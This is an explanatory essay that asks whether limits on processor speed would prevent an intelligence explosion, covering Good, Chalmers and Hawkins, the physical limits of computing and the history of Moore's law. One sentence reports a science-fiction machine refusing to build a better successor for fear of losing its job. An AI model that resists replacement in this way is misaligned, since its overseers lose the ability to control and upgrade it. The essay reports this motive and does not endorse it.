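# Would a Limit on Processor Speed Stop the Growth of Machine Intelligence?

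## What is the argument from a processor speed limit?

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence that occurs because each system helps to build a more capable successor. Many writers call this the technological singularity, although that term is also used more loosely. Every AI system runs on processors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, and processors cannot keep getting faster forever. Critics commonly object that self-improving machines must therefore stop getting smarter at some point.

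The statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

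Speed plays no part in that passage. Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, and machines eventually to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain. But the brain uses a vast number of slow parts at once, and Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. He was not certain of this, since a machine with reliable components might need fewer operations than a brain does. He also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and replied that the machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment. So in the founding text, growth comes from better designs or more parts, and does not require any single part to keep getting faster.

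In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) describes a related argument, which he calls the "speed explosion" and traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines with human-level ability now do that work. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, the next takes six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds 4, so speed would double infinitely many times within four years. Chalmers points out that the speed explosion and Good's intelligence explosion are logically independent, so either could happen without the other, though they work well together. A limit on processor speed would clearly stop the speed explosion, but it is much less clear that it would stop Good's.

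Jeff Hawkins thought that limits on computers would prevent runaway growth in machine intelligence. Hawkins founded the handheld-computer firm Palm and later Numenta, a company that models computer memory on the human neocortex. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked him and other technologists about the singularity, and he answered that "in the end there are limits to how big and fast computers can run". He said self-improving machines would bring computing to the same place, only a bit sooner. In the magazine's special report, *The Singularity* (Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues, 2008), he explained that exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time exponentially, and that there are always limits to that. He accepted that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, and that it might happen quickly, but he ruled out runaway growth.

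### The four premises

Hawkins spoke in a few sentences and left some steps out. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Runaway intelligence needs ever faster processors.
2. Physics or engineering caps processor speed.
3. Nothing else can substitute for speed.
4. The cap lies too low for a runaway.

Therefore there will be no runaway intelligence.

Premises 1 and 3 look alike, and a strict reading of premise 1 already includes premise 3. They are easier to tell apart if premise 1 means that growth requires ever more processing, which usually comes from greater speed, and premise 3 means that no other source would be enough. On that reading, the conclusion needs all four premises, as removing each in turn shows.

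If premise 1 is false, a machine can become far more capable on the hardware it already has, for example by finding better methods of learning or reasoning. Defenders of the intelligence explosion usually have something like this in mind. Muehlhauser (2012) wrote that an explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, which is a condition on the program's results rather than its processor.

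Critics argue for premise 2 at the greatest length, and it has the most support from physics. Without it, the argument contains no obstacle to the growth of machine intelligence. It matters whether the speed cap comes from physics or engineering, because a new design can raise a cap set by engineering problems such as excessive heat or high prices.

Now suppose that premise 3 is false. Growth does need more and more processing, but a larger number of processors can supply it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a paper on the economics of Good's thesis, lists what a machine could invest in to get more thinking done: more computing power, faster computers, or better cognitive algorithms. A speed limit blocks only the faster computers. According to the forum post *Why AI may not foom*, hardware that is twice as fast should find upgrades twice as fast, and so should twice as much hardware,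 if the machine can divide the search perfectly among its parts. The post treats perfect division as a reasonable approximation. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition, because some steps can't start until others finish, and extra processors don't shorten the wait.

In a note to his earlier essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, would run into organisational problems it could not overcome, as firms and countries can when they grow too large. He thought other explanations of the evidence were more acceptable, but a defender of premise 3 would have to establish a claim of this sort.

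Finally, the fourth premise could be false even if the first three are true. There would then be a cap that nothing gets around, but it would be high. Growth would stop only after machines had far surpassed people, which is not what the objection was meant to establish. A rough calculation shows how high the cap might be. The web page *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the site of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a chip that imitates a brain so wastefully that its transistors (the tiny switches that make up a processor) must change state 1,000 times in a row for every spike of a neuron. If the switches are a million times faster than neurons, which was Good's ratio for pulse rates, the imitation brain still thinks a thousand times faster than the original. The ratio is loose and imitating a brain may be harder than this, but on these numbers a cap at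 the speed forecast in the 1960s would be far above human level.

Hawkins's wording is stronger than the bare speed argument in one respect, because he limits how big computers can get as well as how fast. That rules out adding hardware as a way around premise 3, but it doesn't rule out better algorithms. For those he had a separate argument, that experience and training largely define intelligence, not just brain size or algorithms. That may be right, but it is an objection about learning, and its strength doesn't depend on whether processors have a speed limit. He gave no figure for premise 4. His claim that self-improving machines would end up "in the same place" as ordinary engineering is about who gets there first, and the level they both reach could be very high.

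### What "processor speed" can mean

Premise 2 could be about any of four quantities. It is true of some and doubtful of others, and someone can switch from one to another mid-argument without anyone noticing.

*Clock speed* is the number of cycles a processor completes per second, measured in hertz. A cycle is the processor's basic time step, and a 3-gigahertz chip completes three billion of them each second.

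*Serial speed* is how fast a chain of steps can run when each step needs the result of the one before. It depends on the clock speed and on how many cycles each step takes. For example, reducing a multiplication from four cycles to two doubles the serial speed of a long chain of multiplications without changing the clock speed.

*Throughput* is the total number of operations a machine performs per second, counting all the parts that work at the same time. It can describe one chip or a building full of them, but in arguments about processors it usually refers to a single chip.

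*Compute* is the total number of operations used to train an AI system (the stage when it learns from data) or to run it. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that may have a fractional part. Compute is an amount, while the other three are rates, and it grows with both the number of chips and how long they run.

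An example shows how they differ. Suppose a chip has a 3-gigahertz clock and 8 cores, which are units that can carry out instructions independently of each other. Each core completes one operation per cycle. The manufacturer then releases a 16-core model with the same clock speed, and a customer buys a thousand of these and dedicates them all to one AI system for 30 days.

| | One 8-core chip | One 16-core chip | 1,000 16-core chips |
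|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 3 gigahertz | 3 gigahertz | 3 gigahertz |
| Serial speed (dependent steps per second) | 3 billion | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| Throughput per chip (operations per second) | 24 billion | 48 billion | 48 billion |
| Compute over 30 days (operations) | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

Three billion steps that must run one after another take one second on any of these machines. A batch of 48 billion independent operations takes two seconds on the first chip and one on the second. The compute available to the system rose two thousandfold, but someone who looked only at the top two rows would conclude that processors had stopped improving.

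Clock speed did level off around 2005, and AI kept advancing. Published versions of the objection also shift from one quantity to another. In Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*, Eric Holloway argued that when processors stop improving, AI will stop improving too or its improvements will bring ever smaller returns. He identified throughput as the bottleneck, but his evidence for a limit was that transistors can shrink only so far, which restricts what fits on one chip but not how many chips a company can buy.

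Buying more chips has its own limits, mostly financial in the short run. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* took a machine of 1.5 trillion operations per second as the best of its day and observed that one could do better without new technology, just by doubling the number of chips. The US government had ordered a machine of twice that power, which cost 94 million dollars, and Bostrom concluded that even massive extra funding would buy only a very modest increase in the short term. Total compute is therefore limited at any given moment, but the limit depends on money, factories and electricity, and changes with them.

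The fifth quantity, *effective compute*, is not a measure of processor speed, but it may be closest to what the argument is about. It is compute multiplied by the gain from *algorithmic progress*, which is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable system. If a new method trains an equally good system with half the operations, the customer with the thousand chips has twice as much effective compute on the same hardware. A defender of premise 3 has to hold that this kind of gain also runs out, which can't be shown from facts about transistors.

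### Three different conclusions

People who say that hardware limits rule out an intelligence explosion may mean that growth never becomes infinite, that it stops eventually, or that it stops before machines far surpass people.

Almost no one disputes that growth never becomes infinite. Chalmers does describe a process that would make it infinite. Each generation of machines takes two years of its own working time to produce a successor twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, so within four calendar years both speed and intelligence pass every finite level. He then says this cannot happen if relativity and quantum mechanics are correct, or even if energy is finite in a classical universe. He reserves the strict sense of "singularity" for that impossible case and uses the word himself for Good's mechanism, with or without any infinity. By "explosive," Good likewise meant only far faster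 than had ever occurred before in any science. Hawkins is right to complain that a singularity is a point where some value goes to infinity, but Good's thesis does not require infinite growth.

The claim that growth eventually stops is stronger than the claim that it never becomes infinite. A sum of money at compound interest, for example, can grow for ever and still be finite on every date. Premises 1 to 3 do imply that growth stops. Many believers in an intelligence explosion would also accept that conclusion, because the matter and energy within reach are finite. Chalmers expects speed and intelligence to be pushed towards the limits of what is physically possible, and growth would stop if they reached those limits.

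The dispute is over whether growth stops before machines far surpass people, and on this point the argument depends on premise 4. Chalmers describes a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In a later reply to commentators, Chalmers defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to that level, which takes a finite number of steps however high the level is. For example, if superintelligence meant a hundred times human intelligence on some sensible scale, 49 improvements of 10 percent would be enough. The mechanism has to keep working only until machines reach that level, and could fail completely afterwards. It may fail sooner if each gain makes the next one harder to find, but then diminishing returns would have stopped growth, and a speed limit would be at most one cause of them.

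A ceiling below that level is possible. In 1962 Good considered one under which machines would retrieve information, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of their work would look uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. Hawkins, though sceptical, seems to agree with him on this point, since he expects machines more intelligent than humans. His limit must therefore be above the human level, but he doesn't say whether it is slightly or far above.

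## What limits does physics set on how fast a machine can compute?

Physics does limit processor speed, as premise 2 requires. But there are several limits, they apply to different quantities, and some would not apply to a machine that didn't use silicon. Transistors set the limits closest to current performance, and quantum mechanics sets the most distant ones.

### The transistor

Processors use field-effect transistors as switches. In each transistor, current can flow between two terminals through a strip of semiconductor called the channel. A thin insulating layer separates the channel from a third terminal above it, the gate. A voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel, and the transistor conducts. Without that voltage, the charge leaves and an energy barrier blocks the current.

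Every switch moves charge, which takes energy. According to *Electron Spin for Classical Information Processing* (2009), this energy equals the charge multiplied by the change in gate voltage, and all of it becomes heat. *Transmission Engineering as a route to Subthermal Switching* (2015) calculates that if the gate acts as a capacitor with capacitance C, charging it to voltage V wastes CV²/2. Halving the voltage therefore cuts the loss to a quarter, which is a strong reason to lower it.

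Thermal noise limits how far the supply voltage can be lowered. Electrons have random thermal energy, and the share with enough to leak over a barrier of height E is about exp(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. At room temperature, each tenfold cut in this leakage requires at least 60 millivolts, so a swing of 200 millivolts can reduce the current by a factor of about 2,000 at most. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) puts the minimum supply voltage at roughly 200 millivolts; chips at the time used 0.5 to 2 volts. Leakage wastes power even when a transistor is idle. *Energy Dissipation and Transport in Nanoscale Devices* (2010) reports that in processors of around that year, leakage could use as much power as switching, or more. Leakage also increases with temperature, and the power it wastes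 heats the chip further.

Size has a floor for a different reason. Quantum mechanics lets an electron pass through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, which physicists call tunnelling, and the chance of this rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* (2015) combines both kinds of leak in one formula for the lowest barrier that still keeps a 0 distinguishable from a 1:

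E = kT ln 2 + (ħ ln 2)² / 8ma²

Here a is the width of the barrier, m is the mass of the electron and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The first term covers thermal hopping and the second covers tunnelling. With the mass of a free electron at 300 kelvin, the two terms are equal when the barrier is about half a nanometre wide, or two to three atoms. Below that width the tunnelling term is larger, and narrowing the barrier further makes each switch use more energy.

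This standard is very lenient because the formula allows a barrier that fails half the time. To reduce thermal errors to one in 10¹⁵, the barrier must be about 50 times kT ln 2. Practical transistors have problems at larger sizes. Markov reports that the insulator under the gate had already thinned to about half a nanometre, so a few missing atoms could change a transistor's behaviour. Manufacturers responded with a fin-shaped channel and a gate that wraps around it, which allows a thicker insulator and reduces leakage. Tunnelling is unavoidable, but the size at which it makes a transistor unreliable depends partly on the design.

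Heat also limits how fast a chip can run. A chip sheds heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than its coolant, and it can't run much above 400 kelvin, so any cooling system has a maximum number of watts per square centimetre it can remove. The number of active transistors per square centimetre, multiplied by the energy per switch and the switching rate, can't exceed that maximum. *Electron Spin for Classical Information Processing* gives the example of a future chip running at 10 gigahertz with only 5 percent of its transistors active. It would give off 2 megawatts per square centimetre, close to the heat load in a rocket nozzle.

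Individual transistors can switch much faster than a processor's clock. Sandberg's 1999 review, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, cites one that switched in 7.8 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while a cycle at 3 gigahertz lasts 333 picoseconds. Some of the gap exists because a signal must pass through many transistors in a row each cycle. But heat would remain a problem even with much better switches. One design for a single-molecule transistor would use only 10⁻¹⁸ joules each time it switched at full speed, yet a computer the size of a sugar cube made of these transistors, each switching ten trillion times a second, would release the energy of the Hiroshima bomb every six seconds.

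*Design of a molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* (2025) also describes a way to reduce the heat. If the designer halves the current and doubles the number of transistors, each one runs half as fast, the total number of switches per second stays the same, and the power falls by half. Heat therefore limits serial speed much more than throughput. This weakens premise 3, at least for work that can easily be split into parts that run in parallel.

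### Light and the size of a machine

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 million metres per second. Light travels 10 centimetres during one cycle of a 3-gigahertz clock, so a signal can't go out and return within a cycle if the distance each way is more than 5 centimetres. Signals in real wires are slower, because thin wires have high resistance and thick ones take up room. According to Markov, a clock cycle had become far too short for a signal to cross a whole chip, and wires were falling further behind transistors with every generation.

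A faster clock therefore needs a smaller machine, unless distant parts can wait for signals. The delay also limits how much parallel processors can speed up a single problem. Markov cites a 1988 paper by Fisher for the result that, on a flat chip, the work behind an answer produced in t steps grows no faster than t³. Signals can arrive in that time only from parts within a distance proportional to t, the number of those parts grows as t², and each has done at most t steps of work. Ignoring constant factors, a problem that takes one processor 10¹² steps needs at least 10⁴ steps on a flat machine and 10³ on a three-dimensional one, however many processors they have. These limits still allow speed-ups of about 10⁸ and 10⁹ respectively.

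Sandberg applied this to "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of a planet or larger. His measure of a machine's unity is the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

which is roughly the number of steps a part takes while it waits for news from the other end. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres per second and its neurons take about a millisecond per step, so S is about 1. A 1999 microprocessor scored about a hundredth or less, and the internet about 3. Because the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, Sandberg estimated that a humanlike mind at normal speed could spread over at most 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. If the same mind ran a thousand times faster, the limit would be 30 kilometres.

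His example of a Jupiter brain, Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material 9,000 kilometres in radius, with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Each part is 0.3 millimetres across, small enough for light to cross it in one picosecond step. Connections fill nearly the whole interior, and the processing parts form a layer only 1,350 metres thick at the surface. A message between distant parts takes about 4 × 10¹⁰ steps. Uranos, a swarm of machines around a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun, has far more energy available, but its messages take 11 minutes on average.

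A larger machine therefore has more memory and throughput but is less unified. Sandberg conjectured that a large mind could work in layers, with fast local parts handling most tasks and a slower whole directing them, much as human reflexes act before conscious thought. He also inferred that individual processors can't keep getting more powerful in the long run, so intelligence would have to depend on parallel systems. This is close to Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would be "ultraparallel".

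Cooling also limits a machine's size, because a sphere produces heat throughout its volume but radiates it only from its surface. By Sandberg's formula, a sphere that produces just one watt per cubic metre and can withstand 1,000 kelvin can have a radius of at most 170 kilometres. Radiators or a more open structure would raise that limit.

### The cost of erasing a bit

Better engineering can reduce most of the heat a processor produces, but erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat that doesn't depend on the device. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer identified this minimum in 1961 in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*. He pictured a bit as a particle in one of two hollows separated by a hump, with the left hollow for 0 and the right for 1. Erasing the bit means putting the particle in the right hollow, wherever it started.

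If the machine had a record of the particle's position, it could push the particle over the hump and recover the energy as the particle rolled down the other side. But computers normally apply the same push whatever the data. Without friction, no single push can bring the particle to rest on the right from both starting points. If one could, the same motion in reverse would take a particle from one starting point to two different places, which the laws of mechanics don't allow. Friction has to remove the difference between the two starting points, and it produces heat.

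The minimum amount follows from entropy, which is k ln W for a system that could be in any of W equally likely states. Before the erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 1, so the number of possible states halves:

k ln W − k ln (W/2) = k ln 2

The total entropy of a closed system can't fall, by the second law of thermodynamics, so erasing a bit must add at least k ln 2 to the entropy of the surroundings. Heat Q released at temperature T adds entropy Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2, which is the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012, and *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites further tests, including one on a single atom.

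Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, however fast the erasure, so it restricts speed only when power or cooling is scarce. At room temperature, one watt can power at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per second. Sandberg calculated that a cubic centimetre holding 10¹² bits, each erased 10¹⁵ times per second, would produce 2.8 megawatts of heat and vaporise.

Running a computer cold saves energy overall only where the surroundings are already cold, as in deep space. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can use less. But on Earth a refrigerator then has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect refrigerator uses as much energy as the cooling saves. At 150 kelvin, for example, each erasure takes half as much energy as at room temperature, and pumping out the heat takes the other half.

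Reversible computing is a better way around the limit, which applies to steps that lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Landauer considered machines that keep enough of their inputs to make every step reversible, but he thought their memory would fill up with intermediate results and that clearing it would release the heat they had avoided. He concluded that irreversible steps are essential to computing.

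In 1973 Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, showed that a machine can compute without erasing information. It runs a calculation forwards while keeping a record, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards. The backward run undoes the record step by step, so the machine never has to erase it. Bennett later wrote in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, a defence of the principle, that this works for any deterministic computation that is allowed to keep a copy of its input, and needn't take much more time or memory. Landauer, who had thought otherwise, came to agree, and wrote in *Information is physical* (1991) that computers have no unavoidable energy consumption per step.

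Reversible computers usually have to run slowly to save energy. In most designs the heat per step is proportional to the force that drives the computation forward, and it reaches zero only as the speed does. Some idealised designs, such as one that computes with colliding balls, run at full speed with no loss, but they need complete isolation from outside noise. Every real machine also makes errors, and correcting an error erases information, which releases heat. The molecular transistor could use 10⁻²⁴ joules per switch, far below the Landauer limit, but only in reversible circuits and at a millionth of its maximum speed. Markov doubted the practical value of reversible computing. Superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin had gone below the limit but apparently didn't scale up, and ordinary chips lose 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and signal boosters, where reversible logic saves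 nothing.

### Energy and the quantum limits

Even a machine that produced no heat would need energy to change state quickly. The mathematician Hans Bremermann put a number on this in 1962. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, started from the fact that a machine of mass m contains at most the energy mc². He read Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as saying that a measurement of duration Δt can't determine energy more finely than h/Δt, where h is Planck's constant. The machine's energy then divides into at most mc²Δt/h distinguishable units, and if each unit carries one bit, the rate can't exceed

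mc²/h ≈ 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram

Bremermann, one of the first people to propose an ultimate limit on computing, rounded this up to 2 × 10⁴⁷ per gram. He wanted to show that speed alone would not solve hard problems, and he thought machines would also need better methods. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, would process fewer than about 10⁹³ bits, while chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves.

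He offered the limit as a conjecture, and his derivation has not held up well. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle, which doesn't say how long a measurement of energy must take. Landauer disliked this style of argument. Sandberg quotes his remark that anyone can write E = h/t on a napkin: "The trouble begins when people publish their napkins." But later papers have derived limits of the same general form from firmer premises. *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* derives one from the speed of light and a bound on information storage, and *Quantum speed limits and the maximal rate of information production* (Deffner, 2019) derives others from how fast quantum states can change.

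That rate has an exact bound, which Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved in 1998. They asked how soon a quantum system can reach a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from its starting state. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. A quantum state is a mixture of components with energies Eₙ and weights pₙ, and each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The real part of the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is the sum of pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ), and the overlap has to reach zero. For any x ≥ 0,

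cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Applying this to every component and adding up gives 1 − 4Et/h plus a term that vanishes when the overlap does, where E is the average energy above the system's lowest possible energy. So the overlap can't reach zero until 4Et/h is at least 1:

t ≥ h/4E

An older bound used only the spread of a system's energy, so it didn't rule out that a system with little average energy but a huge spread could change arbitrarily fast. The new bound rules this out because it uses the average energy. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, later showed that a system can reach the combined bound exactly only when its average energy and its spread are equal.

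If each change to an orthogonal state counts as one operation, the maximum rate is 4E/h, or about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for the full mass-energy of a kilogram. This rate applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. A system that passes through a long sequence of different states can go only half as fast, at 2E/h, so each extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10³³ operations per second. The theorem is about changes of state, so it limits computing only to the extent that each operation has to end in a distinguishable state, which is a natural way to count operations but still a choice.

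The physicist Seth Lloyd used the faster rate in 2000 to describe an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, arrived at 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The figure depends on some drastic assumptions:

- All of the laptop's mass becomes energy that does logic. In ordinary computers nearly all of it stays locked up in the particles they consist of. To use its full memory of about 10³¹ bits, the laptop has to be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion.
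- Someone has complete control over the state of that plasma and shields it from every outside disturbance.
- Fewer than one operation in 10¹⁰ goes wrong. Even at that error rate, removing the errors requires about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

Lloyd did not predict that anyone would build this, and he saw the heat as a reason to run below the maximum. His more modest estimate assumes that the matter stays intact. A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stores one bit and the usual forces between nuclei and electrons carry out the logic, each bit can change about 10¹⁵ times per second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Sandberg gives the same 10¹⁵ changes per second as the ceiling for molecular computers, because faster changes involve more energy than chemical bonds can withstand. This ceiling is probably the most informative of the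 remote limits on serial speed for anything made of molecules.

The total of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second doesn't depend on how the laptop divides its work. If it spreads its energy over twice as many logic gates, each runs half as fast. The plasma version is extremely parallel, because a bit can flip 10 billion times while a signal crosses the laptop. In Lloyd's analysis, making the computation fully serial requires compressing the kilogram into a black hole about 10⁻²⁷ metres in radius, which would evaporate after 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. It is not known whether a black hole can compute at all.

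| Limit | Size | What it caps | Law of nature or property of silicon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal leakage | Supply voltage of about 200 millivolts | Energy per operation, which can't fall below what that voltage requires | A law for switches that hold back charge with a barrier; the exact floor depends on the circuit |
| Tunnelling | Barriers about half a nanometre wide | Throughput per chip, by limiting how many transistors fit | Tunnelling is a law; the smallest usable transistor depends on material and design |
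| Heat removal | Depends on the cooling | Serial speed and throughput per chip | Property of the chip and its cooling |
| Speed of light | 10 centimetres per cycle at 3 gigahertz | Serial speed, when a step needs distant data | Law of nature |
| Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit at 300 kelvin | Energy per operation, for operations that erase | Law of nature, but reversible steps escape it |
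| Strength of chemical bonds | About 10¹⁵ changes per second | Serial speed | Property of all molecular matter, not only silicon |
| Bremermann's limit | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram | Total rate | Proposed as a law; the original derivation was faulty |
| Margolus–Levitin bound | 4E/h, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for one kilogram | Total rate for a given energy, and so also serial speed | Law of nature |

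## What has happened to processor speed since Moore's law was proposed?

Heat removal was the first of these limits to stop a trend, ending more than thirty years of rising clock speeds in the mid-2000s. Clock speed levelled off far below any limit set by quantum mechanics. The number of components that fit on a chip, which is what Moore's law describes, kept rising, although people often call the levelling-off of clock speed the end of Moore's law.

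### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he made his prediction, which he based on manufacturing cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, pointed out that a component gets cheaper when more of them share a chip and its packaging. But each extra component adds a chance of a defect that ruins the chip, so beyond some number the cost per component rises again. The number with the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965, and it had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much, and 65,000 in 1975. He had little data to work from; the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits* reports that he drew his trend line through five points, for 1959 to 1964.

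Circuits stayed close to the line for ten years. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) explained why they would soon fall behind it. He split the 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "device and circuit cleverness", mainly designs that used less of the surface for wiring and insulation. Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have produced a 640-fold rise in those 16 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years, and he suggested that the rate would slow to about one doubling every two years by 1980. People now call this later version Moore's law.

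Neither paper predicts how fast a chip will run. Moore came closest in 1965, when he remarked in a passage about heat that a smaller circuit can run faster for the same power per unit area, but he gave no rate of increase.

### How smaller transistors became faster ones

Robert Dennard's group at IBM worked out the rule behind that remark, now known as Dennard scaling. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) studied how a field-effect transistor's properties change as it shrinks to about a micrometre. The rule requires every voltage to shrink by the same factor as the physical dimensions, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) also describes this requirement.

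The power that a switching transistor turns into heat is

P = C V² f

Here C is the capacitance being charged, V is the supply voltage, and f is the number of charge-discharge cycles per second. Charging and discharging each waste CV²/2 of energy.

A typical new generation of chips shrank every length to 0.7 of its old value. The area of a transistor fell to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so about twice as many fitted in the same space. Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness, so it fell to 0.49/0.7 = 0.7. Voltage also fell to 0.7, so the charge to be moved, CV, fell to 0.49. The current that moves this charge fell only to 0.7, according to *Scaling*, a set of lecture notes from the BGU VLSI Systems Center. Each switch therefore took 0.49/0.7 = 0.7 times as long, and the clock could run 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. Power per transistor, which is proportional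 to CV² times the clock speed, fell to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49. Since twice as many transistors shared each square centimetre, the heat per square centimetre didn't change.

The table compares that generation with one in which the voltage can't fall. All figures are multiples of the previous generation's.

| | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage fixed, clock still rises | Voltage fixed, heat held constant |
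|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance (C) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage (V) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Energy per switch (CV²) | 0.34 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Clock speed (f) | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Transistors per unit area | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Heat per unit area | 1 | 2.04 | 1 |
| Switches per second per unit area | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.43 |

If the voltage stays fixed and designers keep raising the clock speed, the heat per unit area doubles with each generation of chips and is more than eight times as high after three. To hold the heat constant, designers can either slow the clock by 30 percent each generation or leave the clock speed unchanged and let only about 70 percent of the transistors switch at once.

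The last row matters most for the argument about intelligence. Even if the voltage is stuck and cooling never improves, each generation performs 43 percent more switches per second in the same area. The end of Dennard scaling capped clock speed but only slowed the growth of throughput, which had been multiplying by 2.9 each generation.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor starts to conduct at a gate voltage called its threshold. When the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall too, or the transistor switches too slowly. But a lower threshold lets more current leak through when the transistor is off. In an ideal transistor, leakage rises tenfold for every 60 millivolts cut from the threshold, so lowering the threshold from 0.3 volts to 0.21, in line with the factor of 0.7, raises leakage about thirtyfold. Early transistors leaked so little that designers could ignore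 it, but after enough generations, leakage became a large part of a chip's power consumption.

The blog Shape of Code puts the practical barrier at about 1 volt. It also describes a second barrier, which is that the insulator under the gate leaks significantly once it is less than seven atoms thick. Manufacturers overcame the second barrier in 2007 by switching to materials such as hafnium oxide. Transistors kept shrinking, but clock speed did not start rising again.

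The blog gives 2007 as the year clock speeds stalled, while the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020) gives 2005. The fastest chips on sale suggest the earlier date. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740 kilohertz in 1971, and its fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, an average rise of about 30 percent a year. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop processor could reach 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, a rise of 2 or 3 percent a year. At the old rate, it would have run at about 700 gigahertz.

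### What else slowed

Growth in serial speed slowed more gradually than growth in clock speed. The usual measure of serial speed is single-thread performance, which is how quickly one core runs one program. Designers kept improving it by letting a core start several instructions per cycle and predict which ones it would need next. In their standard computer architecture textbook, John Hennessy and David Patterson estimate that single-thread performance grew 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003, 23 percent until 2011, 12 percent until 2015 and about 3.5 percent after that. Later processors have probably improved faster than 3.5 percent a year, but not fast enough to restore the earlier trend.

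New transistors now add little speed. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, began mass production of its "2-nanometre" generation at the end of 2025. According to Money.bg's *Половин век чиповете се подчиняваха на Закона на Мур за чиповете*, these chips run 10 to 15 percent faster than the previous generation at the same power, or use 25 to 30 percent less power. Dennard scaling gave each generation both 43 percent more speed and half the power per transistor.

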